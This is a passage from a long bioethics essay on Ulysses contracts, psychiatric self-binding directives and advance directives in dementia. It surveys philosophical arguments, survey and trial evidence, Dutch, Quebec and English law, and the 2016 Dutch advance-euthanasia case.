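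Davis (2008) argues in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* that doctors should respect a patient's autonomy by looking forward. The patient will have to live with the results of their decision, so they should act in a way that lets her shape her life as she wants over time. If they do only what she asks for this afternoon, she may suffer the consequences for the next two years. For Davis, the directive has authority because it gives her this control over her life, and not merely because she wanted something in the past.

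Alfred will also live with the results, and he will spend far more of his life wanting the earring than fearing it. Davis could answer that a missing earring is trivial, whereas a relapse can take away a person's control of her life for months. That difference is real, but it depends on how bad the outcome is, and critics of paternalism object to overriding people to spare them bad outcomes.

Dougherty's explanation of why the latest answer counts supports Davis more. He argues that rule by one's past self and rule by one's present self are both self-rule, so autonomy alone can't explain why Alfred's "no" overrides his earlier "yes". He thinks people give priority to the present answer because everyone does better under that rule. If so, people with severe episodic illness might do better still with a narrow exception to it. That is a question for evidence, and Schelling says the same about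 any legal power to bind oneself.

*Plans and passing desires.* Spellecy (2003), in *Reviving Ulysses contracts*, answers the charge that enforcing Ulysses contracts is strong paternalism, which overrides a person's considered choice for her own good. He relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which Standing and Lawlor summarise. In this theory, plans are more stable than desires because people don't reconsider a plan every time they have a conflicting desire. Spellecy infers that a patient has genuinely changed her mind only if she has rationally reconsidered her plan. If she hasn't, doctors who enforce the contract are protecting a decision she never gave up, which is only weak paternalism.

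The objection is that people don't normally have to reconsider rationally before they refuse. A woman who has planned her surgery for a year may back out on the way to the operating theatre from dread alone, and the surgeon must still stop. Standing and Lawlor claim that Spellecy's test is free of bias because the assessor looks at how the patient reasoned and ignores what she decided. But they also count desires that conflict with a patient's fundamental plans as evidence that she hasn't changed her mind. Refusing a treatment she had planned to have will often look like such a conflict, whatever her reasons.

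Another defence of these contracts is that the doctors do have the patient's consent. She agreed to this treatment in these circumstances, knowing that she would object, so her agreement is still in force when they treat her. Surgery under anaesthetic seems to work in the same way, but the anaesthetised patient isn't refusing. Someone with full capacity who says "no" withdraws her consent. Even if she had promised to have the treatment, doctors wouldn't be entitled to inject her, just as a surgeon isn't entitled to take a kidney because someone promised it. Staff should therefore record her refusal so that she gets the same review as other people treated by force.

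Standing and Lawlor say that competence comes in degrees, as skill at the guitar does. A patient might easily pass a test of competence when she signs a directive and only just pass when she refuses treatment. Doctors could give more weight to the choice she was better able to make. Or they could require more competence from her than usual, because she has a directive and a history of spiralling.

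Everyone's abilities vary, though. A sharp-minded woman of 40 could use the comparison to bind herself at 75, when she is slower but still quite able to run her own life. When two equally able patients refuse the same drug, raising the bar for one of them means that only her refusal can be overruled. Standing and Lawlor could reply that she asked for the higher bar. That may be a good reply, but it assumes that her earlier request can bind her while she is capable, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

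They also compare the doctor to someone who sees a man about to cross a damaged bridge and can't warn him in time. A soft paternalist, who intervenes only when a choice may not be informed or voluntary, would grab the man, find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does and is competent. Similarly, doctors would hold the patient until she was stable, and she could then cancel the contract.

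The comparison supports a short delay while someone checks whether she is able to decide, but it gives much less support to medicating her. The man on the bridge can answer before anyone interferes further, whereas doctors who medicate the patient until she is stable change her state of mind before they accept her answer. If they have already found that she has capacity, they have the information the soft paternalist was waiting for.

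Standing and Lawlor add that a doctor who lets a dependent patient relapse may wrong her as badly as one who harms her directly. A father who lets his newborn daughter starve is no better than one who smothers her. But a capable patient, unlike the baby, has told her doctor to leave her alone.

Their practical advice about spotting a change of mind is more useful. Suppose Jack has a directive. If he makes an appointment to cancel it and explains why, he has probably changed his mind. If he rejects it only after he has stopped his medication, the police have arrested him and a psychiatrist has arrived, he is more likely to be relapsing. A late rejection isn't conclusive, though, because people often put off rewriting a document after changing their minds about it.

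In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) argues that a person can bind herself only insofar as her earlier decision expresses the values she still holds better than her present decision does. This explains why it is tempting to stop a manic father who is about to give away his children's savings. He still loves his children, and his earlier request to be stopped expresses that love better than what he is now telling the bank. The Subtle Sirens, who change what a man cares about and leave him calm, are a much harder case, because if he has really stopped valuing his home, his earlier order no longer expresses his values.

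The difficulty is that someone else has to decide which values are still the person's own. Schelling describes a patient who begs every night to die and says at midday that he is relieved nobody took him seriously. The day self may forget pain quickly, or the night self may be in a gloom that lifts at dawn. Schelling suspects that looking for the authentic self is a mistake, because both can be authentic.

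Many ordinary choices also fail Franklin-Hall's test. A man who values his health but lights a cigarette is expressing his values badly, yet his friends can't lock him in a room, even if he once asked them to. So a poor fit between a person's values and her present decision doesn't justify force by itself. Poor fit is better understood as a necessary condition for a directive to have any authority.

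None of these arguments gives doctors a convincing reason to medicate a patient by force while she clearly has capacity. At that stage, she can still use a directive to permit a doctor to ring her sister, or to ask her psychiatrist to see her the same day. Schelling notes that the law mostly guards against impulsive decisions by requiring a delay, and a patient could arrange something similar by making withdrawals from a savings account require her sister's signature as well as her own. With these arrangements, people who know what she wanted will already be involved when she loses capacity.

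### The research volunteer who asked for another chance

J.S., a psychiatric patient, agreed to take part in a trial of an experimental drug but refused once he was psychotic. According to Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014), the research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent didn't override his refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his usual antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance to try the drug. The case first appeared in August 1982 in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, where Morton Winston, Sally Winston, Paul Appelbaum and Nancy Rhoden asked whether a research subject can consent to a Ulysses contract.

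The lawyer's decision is easier to defend because this was research. Researchers want volunteers to stay in a trial, so they are badly placed to judge whether a refusal is only a symptom. The freedom to leave also protects volunteers if the drug is making them worse. However, J.S. may have lost a treatment he badly wanted because of a refusal he lacked the capacity to make.

His later plea is a good reason to offer him another place in the trial. It doesn't settle what the unit should do when he refuses the drug again, so they should agree on a plan with him while he is well. He might ask them to stop for the day and try again the next day, with a doctor from outside the trial deciding when several refusals in a row mean he has left. That would give him a better chance of staying in without anyone forcing the drug on him.

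### What people with bipolar disorder say

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, used a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it. The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Of these 565, 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% against.

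Of the supporters who gave reasons, 89% said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or avoiding harm, even though ethicists usually defend these directives as a way of reducing harm. Many respondents described becoming a different person. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained at least once (36% compared with 25%).

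About half of the opponents had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds and forget to update the document. Two-fifths said their thinking when unwell was still valid, and the same number raised concerns about rights or respect. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state, but expected no psychiatrist to believe it. For that person, a directive requiring treatment at the first sign of mania might reflect the psychiatrist's values better than the patient's.

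The survey shows that many people want this option, but it can't show how many. The charity emailed 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed a questionnaire, counting carers as well as patients. People interested in planning ahead were more likely to reply, and most respondents were white, female and well educated. Respondents also read, at the start of the question, that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea.

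It is also unclear how many respondents wanted doctors to override them while they still had capacity. The question was whether others should respect a care plan that the person no longer agreed with "during an episode of illness", and it did not mention capacity. Gergel and colleagues think most respondents assumed they would have lost capacity by then. The respondents described a definite shift in their thinking, and only 12 worried about whether doctors could be sure that capacity had gone.

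If the shift is as clear as respondents say, doctors would rarely have to override a capable refusal. But Standing and Lawlor describe a gradual decline during which many patients still pass the test. Respondents were also recalling their episodes while well, and a change they remember as sudden may have been less clear to a doctor at the time.

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews in Germany with six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals, and on a group discussion with five researchers. Most participants thought the benefits of the directives outweighed the risks, if hospitals were ready to carry them out properly. One patient remembered colleagues trying and failing to get him committed during a manic episode in which he destroyed a great deal, and said he had often wished they had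 succeeded. Participants were more willing to accept early admission than early forced medication. Some thought a few days in a supportive hospital might make the medication unnecessary.

The participants also saw how others could misuse a directive. One professional described relatives who confuse illness with ordinary quarrels about how someone should live, and who might produce the document during a quarrel and say it was time to use it. Patients wanted more than one psychiatrist to decide whether they had lost capacity, including one from outside the treating team. The researchers worried that doctors would give the listed drug without checking whether it still suited the patient. All of this was partly guesswork, because Germany had no specific law on self-binding and participants were imagining how it would work.

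### Trials of advance plans

Researchers have run randomised trials of psychiatric advance directives and of joint crisis plans, which patients and staff write together. Most of these documents record preferences and contain no instruction for doctors to ignore a later refusal, so the trials are only indirect evidence about self-binding.

Alexia Papageorgiou and colleagues (2002) studied 156 people in London who were about to leave hospital after compulsory treatment. Half wrote down their preferences for future care in a booklet. Within a year, hospitals had compulsorily readmitted 19% of that group and 21% of the others, so the booklet apparently made no difference.

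Claire Henderson and colleagues (2004) had better results with joint crisis plans, which 80 people each drew up and agreed on with their clinicians at a meeting. Over the next 15 months, 13% of them were compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of 80 people who had no plan. But a much larger English trial by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), with 569 participants, found almost no difference (18% with plans and 20% without). Clinicians in that trial hadn't always followed the planned procedure, and some had done the planning in routine review meetings, where what the patients wanted got little attention.

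In France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) had peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves, help people write their directives. All 394 participants had been compulsorily admitted to hospital in the previous year. Over the following year, 27% of those offered this help were compulsorily admitted again, compared with 40% of the rest.

The results suggest that the help people get in writing a plan, and whether staff take it seriously, matter more than the document. A patient who trusts the hospital to respect her plan may go in voluntarily. Self-binding might work differently, because someone who asks for compulsory admission at the first warning sign could be admitted more often and still be pleased if each stay is short. Gergel and colleagues rightly say that avoiding compulsory treatment can't be the only measure of success. Researchers testing self-binding would also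 need to count days in hospital, use of force, debts and lost jobs, and ask people afterwards whether their directive had done what they wanted.

### Who signs, what triggers it and who can cancel it

The law is usually reluctant to let people bind themselves against their own later wishes. Schelling points out that an American who checks into a weight-loss camp can make the managers' payment depend on his staying, but can't give them legal power to keep him there when he wants to leave. A contract needs another party, who can always release him from it, and a vow to himself has no legal force. Laws on psychiatric directives make limited exceptions.

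*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Netherlands has had legal rules for these directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020. The patient draws up the directive with a clinician while she has capacity, and both sign it. It describes the circumstances in which she wants compulsory care and what that care should be. When those circumstances arise, a judge has to authorise the care. She can cancel the directive while she has capacity, but not in the situation for which she wrote it.

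Dutch law gives less weight to advance refusals of psychiatric treatment than to advance requests for it. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* compares the Netherlands with Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, advance refusals of treatment for physical illness are binding even if the person may die. Dutch and Swiss doctors can override refusals of psychiatric treatment when the conditions for compulsory care are met, and in Switzerland those conditions don't require a loss of capacity. Of the three, only Germany lets people take the same risks in refusing psychiatric treatment as in refusing treatment for physical illness. If a person can foresee her illness well enough to bind herself to treatment, it is hard to see why her advance refusal should count for less.

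In Washington State, a person with capacity can sign a mental health advance directive, in front of witnesses, consenting to a hospital stay of up to 14 days. If she later loses capacity, she can revoke the directive only if she chose to keep that power when she signed. If she then refuses admission, the hospital may admit her only after examining her, finding with a second professional that she lacks capacity, and concluding that nothing less restrictive would do. She can go straight to court to ask for her release. If she turns out to have capacity, the hospital needs her present consent or the ordinary legal grounds for detaining her, so the directive can override her refusal only while she lacks capacity.

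England and Wales have no specific law on self-binding directives. Under the *Mental Health Act 1983*, professionals can detain people who meet its conditions, whether or not those people have capacity, so they don't need a directive to override a refusal. If someone doesn't meet the conditions, a directive asking for detention can't make it lawful.

The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law that October and comes into force in stages, provides for "advance choice documents", in which people with capacity set out their wishes about future mental health care. Health services must tell people about these documents and help them write one. Clinicians must take the document into account, but it doesn't trigger detention, and people can change it while they have capacity. The Act also requires a risk of serious harm before anyone can be detained. Many people will welcome that, but it may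 make it harder for a man who wants doctors to step in at the first sign of mania, when he has harmed nobody, to get this. He can still use his document to tell the assessors how quickly his last three episodes became dangerous.

### Writing a directive that others can follow

Schelling's greatest worry about giving legal force to self-binding is that others will pressure people into it. Once people can sign away a freedom, employers, courts and spouses can demand that they do. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in jail to a mother convicted of welfare fraud, if she agreed to be sterilised. A husband could similarly tell his wife that he will stay only if she signs a psychiatric directive. If he had no right to make that demand, her signature would be invalid for the same reasons as any other coerced consent.

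Standing and Lawlor therefore want the patient to start the process herself, while she is well. She should already have been through a relapse, so that she knows what she is planning for, and she should choose only treatments that have worked for her before. The directive should name the warning signs and the people who may act on them, and limit how long the treatment can last. She should review it often. It is reasonable to have someone confirm her capacity when she signs, but Gergel and colleagues note that Louisiana requires a clinician to certify capacity for directives about mental illness but not physical illness. That treats the capacity of people with a psychiatric diagnosis as doubtful even when they are well.

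A patient can also say in her directive how much force is too much. Standing and Lawlor borrow this idea from the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, who proposed that people list the circumstances in which others should set their directives aside. A patient might allow staff to keep her on a ward and take her phone, but not to hold her down for an injection. If she then fights the injection, staff can't use her directive to justify forcing it on her.

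## When the person will not recover the ability to decide

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik regularly visited Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She was always cheerful and pleased to see him, although she never knew his name. She enjoyed reading, but her place in the book jumped about from day to day. She listened to the same song over and over and kept painting the same simple pastel shapes. *The Limited Wisdom of Advance Directives* (2005), by the US President's Council on Bioethics, quotes Firlik calling her "one of the happiest people I have ever known".

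The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that when Margo first learned her diagnosis, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Suppose the document is legally valid, and she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Her doctors would still have to ask whether to follow a choice she can't remember when she may die as a result.

Doctors who treat a man for mania can ask him a month later what he wants next time. Margo's doctors can't put the question off, because she will never be well enough to answer it. She will die without the antibiotics, and if her doctors give them to her, she will never understand what they did.

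The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that advance directives work best for people who become permanently unconscious, because they have no new wishes or pleasures that could conflict with the document. Margo has many pleasures, and she can enjoy them only if she stays alive.

### Dworkin's argument for following the document

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. People have an experiential interest in enjoying themselves and in avoiding pain and boredom. They have a critical interest in the things they value turning out well, whether or not they feel anything as a result. For example, a father has a critical interest in his children's success, and a sailor in the survival of his boat.

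Experiential interests end when the person stops enjoying the thing. Giving a grown woman a doll because she loved dolls at six doesn't benefit her. But after the sailor dies, his friends can still look after the boat for his sake. Dworkin infers that Margo can still have a critical interest in avoiding a life she would have found undignified, even though she no longer understands that interest.

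*The problem of value change* explains how Dworkin then uses the example of smoking to argue about why autonomy matters. People let each other smoke, even when the smoker agrees that it is bad for him. If we respected people's choices only because they usually know what is good for them, we would have no reason to respect that one. On Dworkin's "integrity view", autonomy matters because it lets people shape a whole life according to their own character and convictions.

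A person who can't follow one complicated medical decision may still be able to do this. Dworkin thinks that someone with severe dementia can't do it at all, and so can't form new critical interests to replace her old ones. But she is still the same individual, so the critical interests she formed earlier remain hers and are still her most important interests. Margo's document expresses them, so her doctors should withhold the antibiotics.

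This is the best-known defence of precedent autonomy, the claim that respecting a person's self-government includes following choices she made before she lost capacity. On this view, the doctors have two separate reasons to follow the document, and a critic has to answer both. Following it respects Margo's autonomy, and it is also better for her.

### Whether it is too late to help the earlier Margo

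The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that decisions can affect only the present and the future. The doctors may regret that Margo's old wishes went unfulfilled, but they can't go back and fulfil them, so Dresser thinks they should do what is best for Margo as she is now.

The sailor's boat is a good answer to this as a general claim, but it fits Margo less well. The boat is still afloat, so the sailor's friends can give him everything he wanted. Margo wanted not to live with dementia, and she already does. Letting her die of pneumonia would only shorten that part of her life. Dworkin could reply that a shorter period is still better than a longer one, and that her family would remember less of it. That may be true, but it is a smaller benefit than sparing her dementia altogether.

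Dresser also points out that people with capacity can drop a plan when it stops suiting them. Strict adherence to directives denies this freedom to people like Margo. Arguably, Margo hasn't changed her mind, since she doesn't know the document exists. But she still can't tear it up, as a healthy woman could if she found that she was happier than she had feared.

The President's Council thinks the case for giving Margo antibiotics is compelling. It also suggests that every living person may have an interest in being alive and cared for by others, however unhappy they are. That interest would also count against following the directives of suffering patients, so the claim is much stronger than Dresser's argument about Margo requires.

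### People who still have values, or at least a will

Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold convictions with the ability to act on them, and dementia can take away one without the other. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on this subject, describes a woman who once valued independence above everything and did not want doctors to prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's. In the middle stages of the disease, she no longer cares about independence. She cares a great deal about her family, but her memory is too poor for her to run her own life.

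Dworkin would let the woman's earlier wishes govern her treatment. Jaworska thinks that what the woman values now should guide it, and that other people should supply the practical ability she lacks. Jaworska's view is persuasive, because a man who can't get to the polling station without help still has political convictions, and the obvious response is to drive him there.

Valuing something takes more than wanting it. Roughly, on Jaworska's account, someone who values her family would think it a mistake to stop caring about them, whereas someone who wants an ice cream doesn't mind if the desire passes. It isn't clear that Margo passes this test. Firlik describes her pleasures, but she might be proud of her painting or might just enjoy it, as people enjoy humming. Applying Jaworska's theory to her would require spending time with her to find out.

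The philosopher Seana Shiffrin requires less, because she thinks an important part of autonomy is controlling one's experiences by making choices. A woman with severe dementia can still pick the blue paint or push away a spoon. On this view, as long as she has a will to exercise, she has a claim to have it protected. Dworkin's defenders reply that choices expressing a person's values matter far more than passing preferences, so the woman's earlier values should take priority when they conflict with what she wants today.

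That may be right about how much weight a passing preference deserves, but it doesn't show that the preference deserves none. Shiffrin's argument is strongest when following the earlier choice means overpowering someone, such as a woman who pulls her arm away from a needle. Withholding antibiotics from Margo doesn't override any choice she has made about them, although it does mean she will never make another choice.

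### Jim's blue car

In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Vogelstein argues that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires she has now and holds competently. His example is Jane, a proud and powerful woman who didn't want to be remembered as someone who "withered away", and who is now severely demented and happy. If Jane has really lost the desires behind her directive, her doctors have no autonomy of hers to weigh and should do what is good for her. The argument does not undermine most directives, because people who are asleep, unconscious or delirious still have their desires, though these are dormant.

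John Davis, the philosopher who defended Ulysses contracts, disagrees. He thinks a former desire usually seems to lack authority only because a new one has replaced it. For example, a man who no longer wants to attend every baseball game now wants to spend his evenings at home. Jane has no new competent desire about antibiotics, so nothing has replaced the old one.

Vogelstein answers with a story. On Monday Jim orders a car in blue, a colour that stands for everything good and holy to him. On Tuesday a rare illness destroys his colour vision and all his memories and ideas of colour. That night the dealer rings Jim's wife, Anne, to confirm the special paint. Jim now has no desire about the colour and never will again. Vogelstein thinks that Anne wouldn't violate Jim's autonomy by choosing another colour, and that Jane's case is no different.

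Jane left instructions and Jim didn't, but suppose Jim had foreseen his illness and asked in advance to be given a blue car even once he had stopped caring about getting one. Vogelstein argues that whether a lost desire counts can't depend on what the person wanted. He adds that people are biased in favour of directives because they want others to follow their own.

The content of the desire does seem to matter, though. Many wishes come with an unspoken condition. Someone who books a table for Friday usually wants it only if he still feels like going out then, so cancelling it when he doesn't wouldn't frustrate his wish. Jim's original order may have been like that, but Jane's directive was explicitly about a time when she would no longer care. To settle the question, Vogelstein needs a case in which a wish like Jane's clearly has no authority. The second version of Jim's story doesn't provide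 one, because people's reactions to it are too mixed.

*Precedent Autonomy, Surviving Interests, and Advance Medical Decisionmaking* (Davis, 2001) gives a positive reason for following the earlier wish. Davis thinks others should respect a person's most inclusive preference, the one she preferred to satisfy over its competitors. For someone with capacity, this is nearly always her latest preference. But while Margo was well, she might have considered the pleasures of a contented life with dementia and decided against them, and she hasn't weighed that choice again since. This is a good argument if she did consider those pleasures, but if she imagined only misery, her refusal didn't take account of the life she now has.

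Dworkin has another counterexample to the view that only present desires count. A Jehovah's Witness temporarily loses capacity and demands a blood transfusion. When he recovers, he is appalled that doctors gave him one. Vogelstein agrees that the doctors violated his autonomy, but says the man's objection was dormant all along, which is why it came back.

A doctor often can't tell whether a desire is dormant or lost. Vogelstein suggests that a desire has probably gone if the patient consistently fails to understand, remember or affirm it. The Witness's recovery confirms that his objection was only dormant, but Margo and Jane won't recover, so nobody can check their desires in the same way.

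Vogelstein also doubts that following the directive is better for Jane. People who think that well-being consists in pleasure don't believe in critical interests. Even if Jane has them, they would have to outweigh all the happiness she has left for her to be better off dead. Few people would insist on following her directive if leaving her untreated would put her through a year of agony before she died. And if pain can outweigh a critical interest, it is hard to see why happiness never could.

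He accepts that respect for people may require giving some weight to desires they no longer have, but denies that this is enough reason to let a happy and otherwise healthy woman die.

### Whether Margo is still the same person

Dresser has a more radical objection. On the psychological account of personal identity, someone survives only while enough memories, beliefs and character traits connect her from one time to the next. If dementia destroys enough of these, the woman who signed the document no longer exists, and the patient is a different person, whose antibiotics the signer had no right to refuse.

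This view would have odd consequences outside medicine. If Margo were now a different person, her husband would be a widower, and the nursing home would have no claim on the savings because they belonged to another woman.

David DeGrazia rejects the argument that Margo must be a new individual because she is no longer a person, in the philosophers' sense of someone with certain higher mental abilities. A swimmer who loses the use of her limbs stops being a swimmer but still exists, and a human being may likewise stop being a person and still exist. Someone who holds the psychological account can still say that the change was drastic enough to produce a new individual.

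Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock ask what would follow if a new individual had replaced the woman who signed the document. If the new individual is a person, she has a right that nobody else run her affairs, so the document has no authority over her. If she isn't a person, they think the woman who signed has "something like a property right" over her, much as people have some control over what happens to their corpses. This comparison is difficult to accept, because she, unlike a corpse, can still enjoy things such as music.

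Jeff McMahan thinks people's special concern for their own future should weaken as their psychological ties to that future weaken. On his view, Margo is still the same individual, but so little connects her to the woman who signed that their interests conflict almost as two people's would. DeGrazia suggests that the earlier woman could strengthen the connection by seeing the years of dementia as part of her own life story. Jaworska replies that this makes self-concern a matter of choice, but a man doesn't gain a reason to worry about Waterloo by including Napoleon in his life story.

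McMahan still sides with the earlier self if the later one is no longer a person, because the earlier self was rational and autonomous and lived most of the life. He also thinks that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in staying alive. Jaworska disputes this, arguing that Margo's survival is vital to her, while a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life. If the woman who signed had only wanted to avoid complications with relatives she didn't much like, the case for antibiotics would be even stronger.

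One must show that Margo is a new individual to conclude that the document has no more authority than a stranger's. Buchanan and Brock's quasi-property right also requires a new individual, and one who isn't a person. But one can argue from weak psychological ties alone that Margo's earlier interests should count for less. This claim is easier to believe and leaves the document some weight. *Research Advance Directives* goes further and argues that people who explain identity by psychological connections shouldn't make a directive's authority depend on strict identity.

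### The Dutch case of 2016

In April 2016 a doctor in a Dutch nursing home ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless the doctor meets six conditions. According to *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022), the most important are that the patient has made a voluntary and well-considered request and is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A written request can replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express their will.

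The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which check the cases doctors report, published the facts in *Key points*. The woman had written a request shortly before her diagnosis and renewed it a year before her death. She didn't want to go through what her mother had in an institution. In the earlier version she asked for euthanasia to take place when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still to some degree able to decide. In the later one she wanted it "when I myself think the time is ripe", and she ended by referring to euthanasia "at my request".

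Her spoken statements about dying kept changing. At home she often said that she wanted to die, and then began to add "But not now." When her general practitioner explained euthanasia, she thought it was going too far. When he mentioned a nursing home, she said that maybe she would want euthanasia then. In the nursing home she was often desperate, restless and exhausted, and she regularly told staff that she wanted to die. But several times when someone discussed dying with her, she said it wasn't that bad yet. The doctor thought she no longer understood the words "euthanasia" and "dementia". Two independent doctors agreed that euthanasia would meet the legal conditions.

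The doctor secretly dissolved 15 mg of a sedative in the woman's coffee, expecting her to refuse it if asked. It had too little effect, so 45 minutes later the doctor injected another 10 mg. About 40 minutes after that, as the doctor began to inject the anaesthetic that starts the procedure, the woman sat up. Her family held her, and the doctor quickly gave her the rest of the drugs.

The committee found that the doctor had not met the legal conditions. The woman had apparently expected to ask for euthanasia herself, so her document didn't clearly replace a spoken request. The doctor should have chosen the more cautious reading in a matter of life and death. The committee also objected that the hidden sedative was meant to stop her from resisting, and held that the doctor should have stopped when she sat up. Even if the woman couldn't understand euthanasia, she might have been able to decide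 that she didn't want a needle in her arm, and Shiffrin would say much the same.

Prosecutors charged the doctor with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. The Law Society of Ireland's *Euthanasia doctor cleared of wrongdoing by Dutch court* (2019) reports that they argued she should have checked whether the woman had changed her mind. The district court acquitted her on 11 September 2019. A disciplinary tribunal had separately given her a warning. Asscher and van de Vathorst's *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (2019) states that the concerns of the committee and the disciplinary court arose mainly from the wording of the directive.

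The Procurator General then asked the Supreme Court to clarify the law. In its judgment of 21 April 2020 in the criminal case, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) found no error in the acquittal and explained when a doctor may follow a written request:

- The document must specifically ask for euthanasia in a situation where advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing her will. Doctors may interpret it in the light of other evidence about her intentions.
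- She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, but the dementia alone can be the cause.
- The doctor may not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition doesn't match the one she described.
- If the doctor expects irrational or unpredictable behaviour, that can be a reason to give the patient medication beforehand.

The court also set aside the disciplinary decision, ruling that the tribunal had wrongly left no room to interpret the request. The doctor's warning still applied, because rulings of this type guide later cases without affecting the parties, as the court explains in *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*.

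The court was right that doctors should look beyond a document's wording, since few people write as carefully as lawyers. But in this case the other evidence was unclear too, because the woman had kept saying "not now". Pans (2022), in a presentation for doctors who advise on euthanasia, leaves open whether she sat up in resistance or because something startled her. Nobody can be sure, and the sedative adds to the uncertainty because it may have muted any objection she had. A doctor who expects to need a sedative should look for signs of objection on several days beforehand, while the patient is fully awake.

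The ruling also supports Dworkin less than it seems to. This woman was suffering badly, so her doctor could appeal to her experiential interests as well as her critical ones. No Dutch doctor could lawfully end Margo's life, whatever she had written, because Margo is happy. Under English law, her advance refusal of antibiotics would bind her doctors, however happy she was, if it was valid and covered her situation.

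### Later Dutch guidance and Quebec's law

After the ruling, the Dutch committees revised their guidance in *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, a supplement to their code. DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reported the change that November. Under the revised code, a doctor need not agree on the time and manner of death with a patient who wouldn't understand the conversation. In *Judgment 2020-118* (2020), a committee relied partly on the ruling when it found that a general practitioner had acted with due care.

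*Unfolding Hidden Narratives* describes euthanasia in advanced dementia as highly exceptional and reports widespread hesitation among doctors. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* examined 14 cases in which doctors followed a written request. These doctors looked for a match between the patient's earlier wishes, what she now expressed and her visible suffering. Agreement among the people involved was also important. But all 14 cases ended in euthanasia, so we can learn little from them about what doctors do when a patient's earlier and present wishes conflict.

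Belgium avoids much of the conflict by allowing euthanasia on an advance written request only if the patient is irreversibly unconscious. This excludes most people with dementia, who are the people likely to want to make such a request.

Quebec began accepting advance requests for medical aid in dying on 30 October 2024. The person must have a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity, and must still have capacity when making the request. She must describe in detail the symptoms that should trigger the aid. Later, two professionals must agree that she repeatedly shows those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably. If she shows that she refuses the aid, they must respect her refusal. Canada's Criminal Code didn't permit advance requests when Quebec's law took effect, so the province's prosecution service told its prosecutors not to charge professionals who followed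 the provincial rules.

The Criminal Code has a narrower provision. Since 2021, it has let some people waive the need to consent again on the day of an assisted death, if assessors have already approved them and they may lose capacity before the chosen date. The waiver fails if the person shows refusal or resistance by words, sounds or gestures, but involuntary movements in response to touch don't count. A doctor whose patient sat up would still have to decide whether the movement was resistance or an involuntary response to touch, but she couldn't disregard it just because the patient lacked capacity.

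Quebec's rule protects people with dementia from having a doctor kill them while they resist, and that protection is very important. But a woman may write a request partly because she fears that she will one day fight off everyone who comes near her. If she does, her resistance will prevent her from getting what she asked for.

### A vegetarian who asks for meat

Care homes face smaller versions of this problem every day. Suppose a woman has been a vegetarian for 50 years because she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. She now has dementia, and at lunch she points to her neighbour's sausages and asks for some.

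She may well have the capacity to choose her own lunch. If she knows what sausages are and why she used to refuse them, and wants one anyway, she has stopped being a vegetarian. The case is harder if she no longer connects sausages with animals.

If she has lost autonomy in Dworkin's sense, his view implies that the staff should refuse her the sausage, because her vegetarianism was a conviction that shaped her life and the taste of a sausage is only an experience. Dresser's view favours giving it to her, because she will enjoy it and nobody can do anything for the woman she used to be. Shiffrin's view also favours giving it to her, because the woman has made a choice about her own experience.

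On Jaworska's theory, the staff should find out whether the woman still cares about animals. If she is upset when she sees someone hurt a lamb on television, she still cares and just can't see what this means for her lunch. The staff should draw that conclusion for her and find her a vegetarian sausage. Vogelstein could agree, since the woman's objection to meat may be dormant. If her concern for animals has gone completely, he would say that giving her a meat sausage doesn't violate her autonomy, but her old conviction might still deserve enough respect to settle something so minor. For Davis, it would matter a good deal if the woman had once told her daughter never to give her meat, even if she begged for it.

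If the woman is a new person, the earlier vegetarian has no more say over her lunch than any other vegetarian does. If she is the same individual with weak ties to her past, her old conviction counts for less, but she also has much less at stake than Margo. Jaworska's argument about vital interests supports saving Margo's life but not serving the woman a sausage. Someone can therefore consistently treat Margo's pneumonia and still refuse to serve the vegetarian meat.

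Francis (2001), in *Decisionmaking at the End of Life*, argues that earlier choices should carry more weight the clearer they are, and that very strong present interests should prevail over unclear choices. This is also sensible advice for everyday decisions such as meals. If a woman refused meat on principle for fifty years and now asks for it, her earlier choice is very clear, and the staff can usually offer her something else she likes. But if she cries for meat at every meal and starts losing weight, her present interest is no longer small, and the staff should let her eat it.

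## When there is no earlier choice, and what later approval adds

Many people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to mention the treatment they turn out to need. Somebody then has to decide for a patient who can't decide now and didn't decide before. Doctors and courts mostly follow a standard order of priority:

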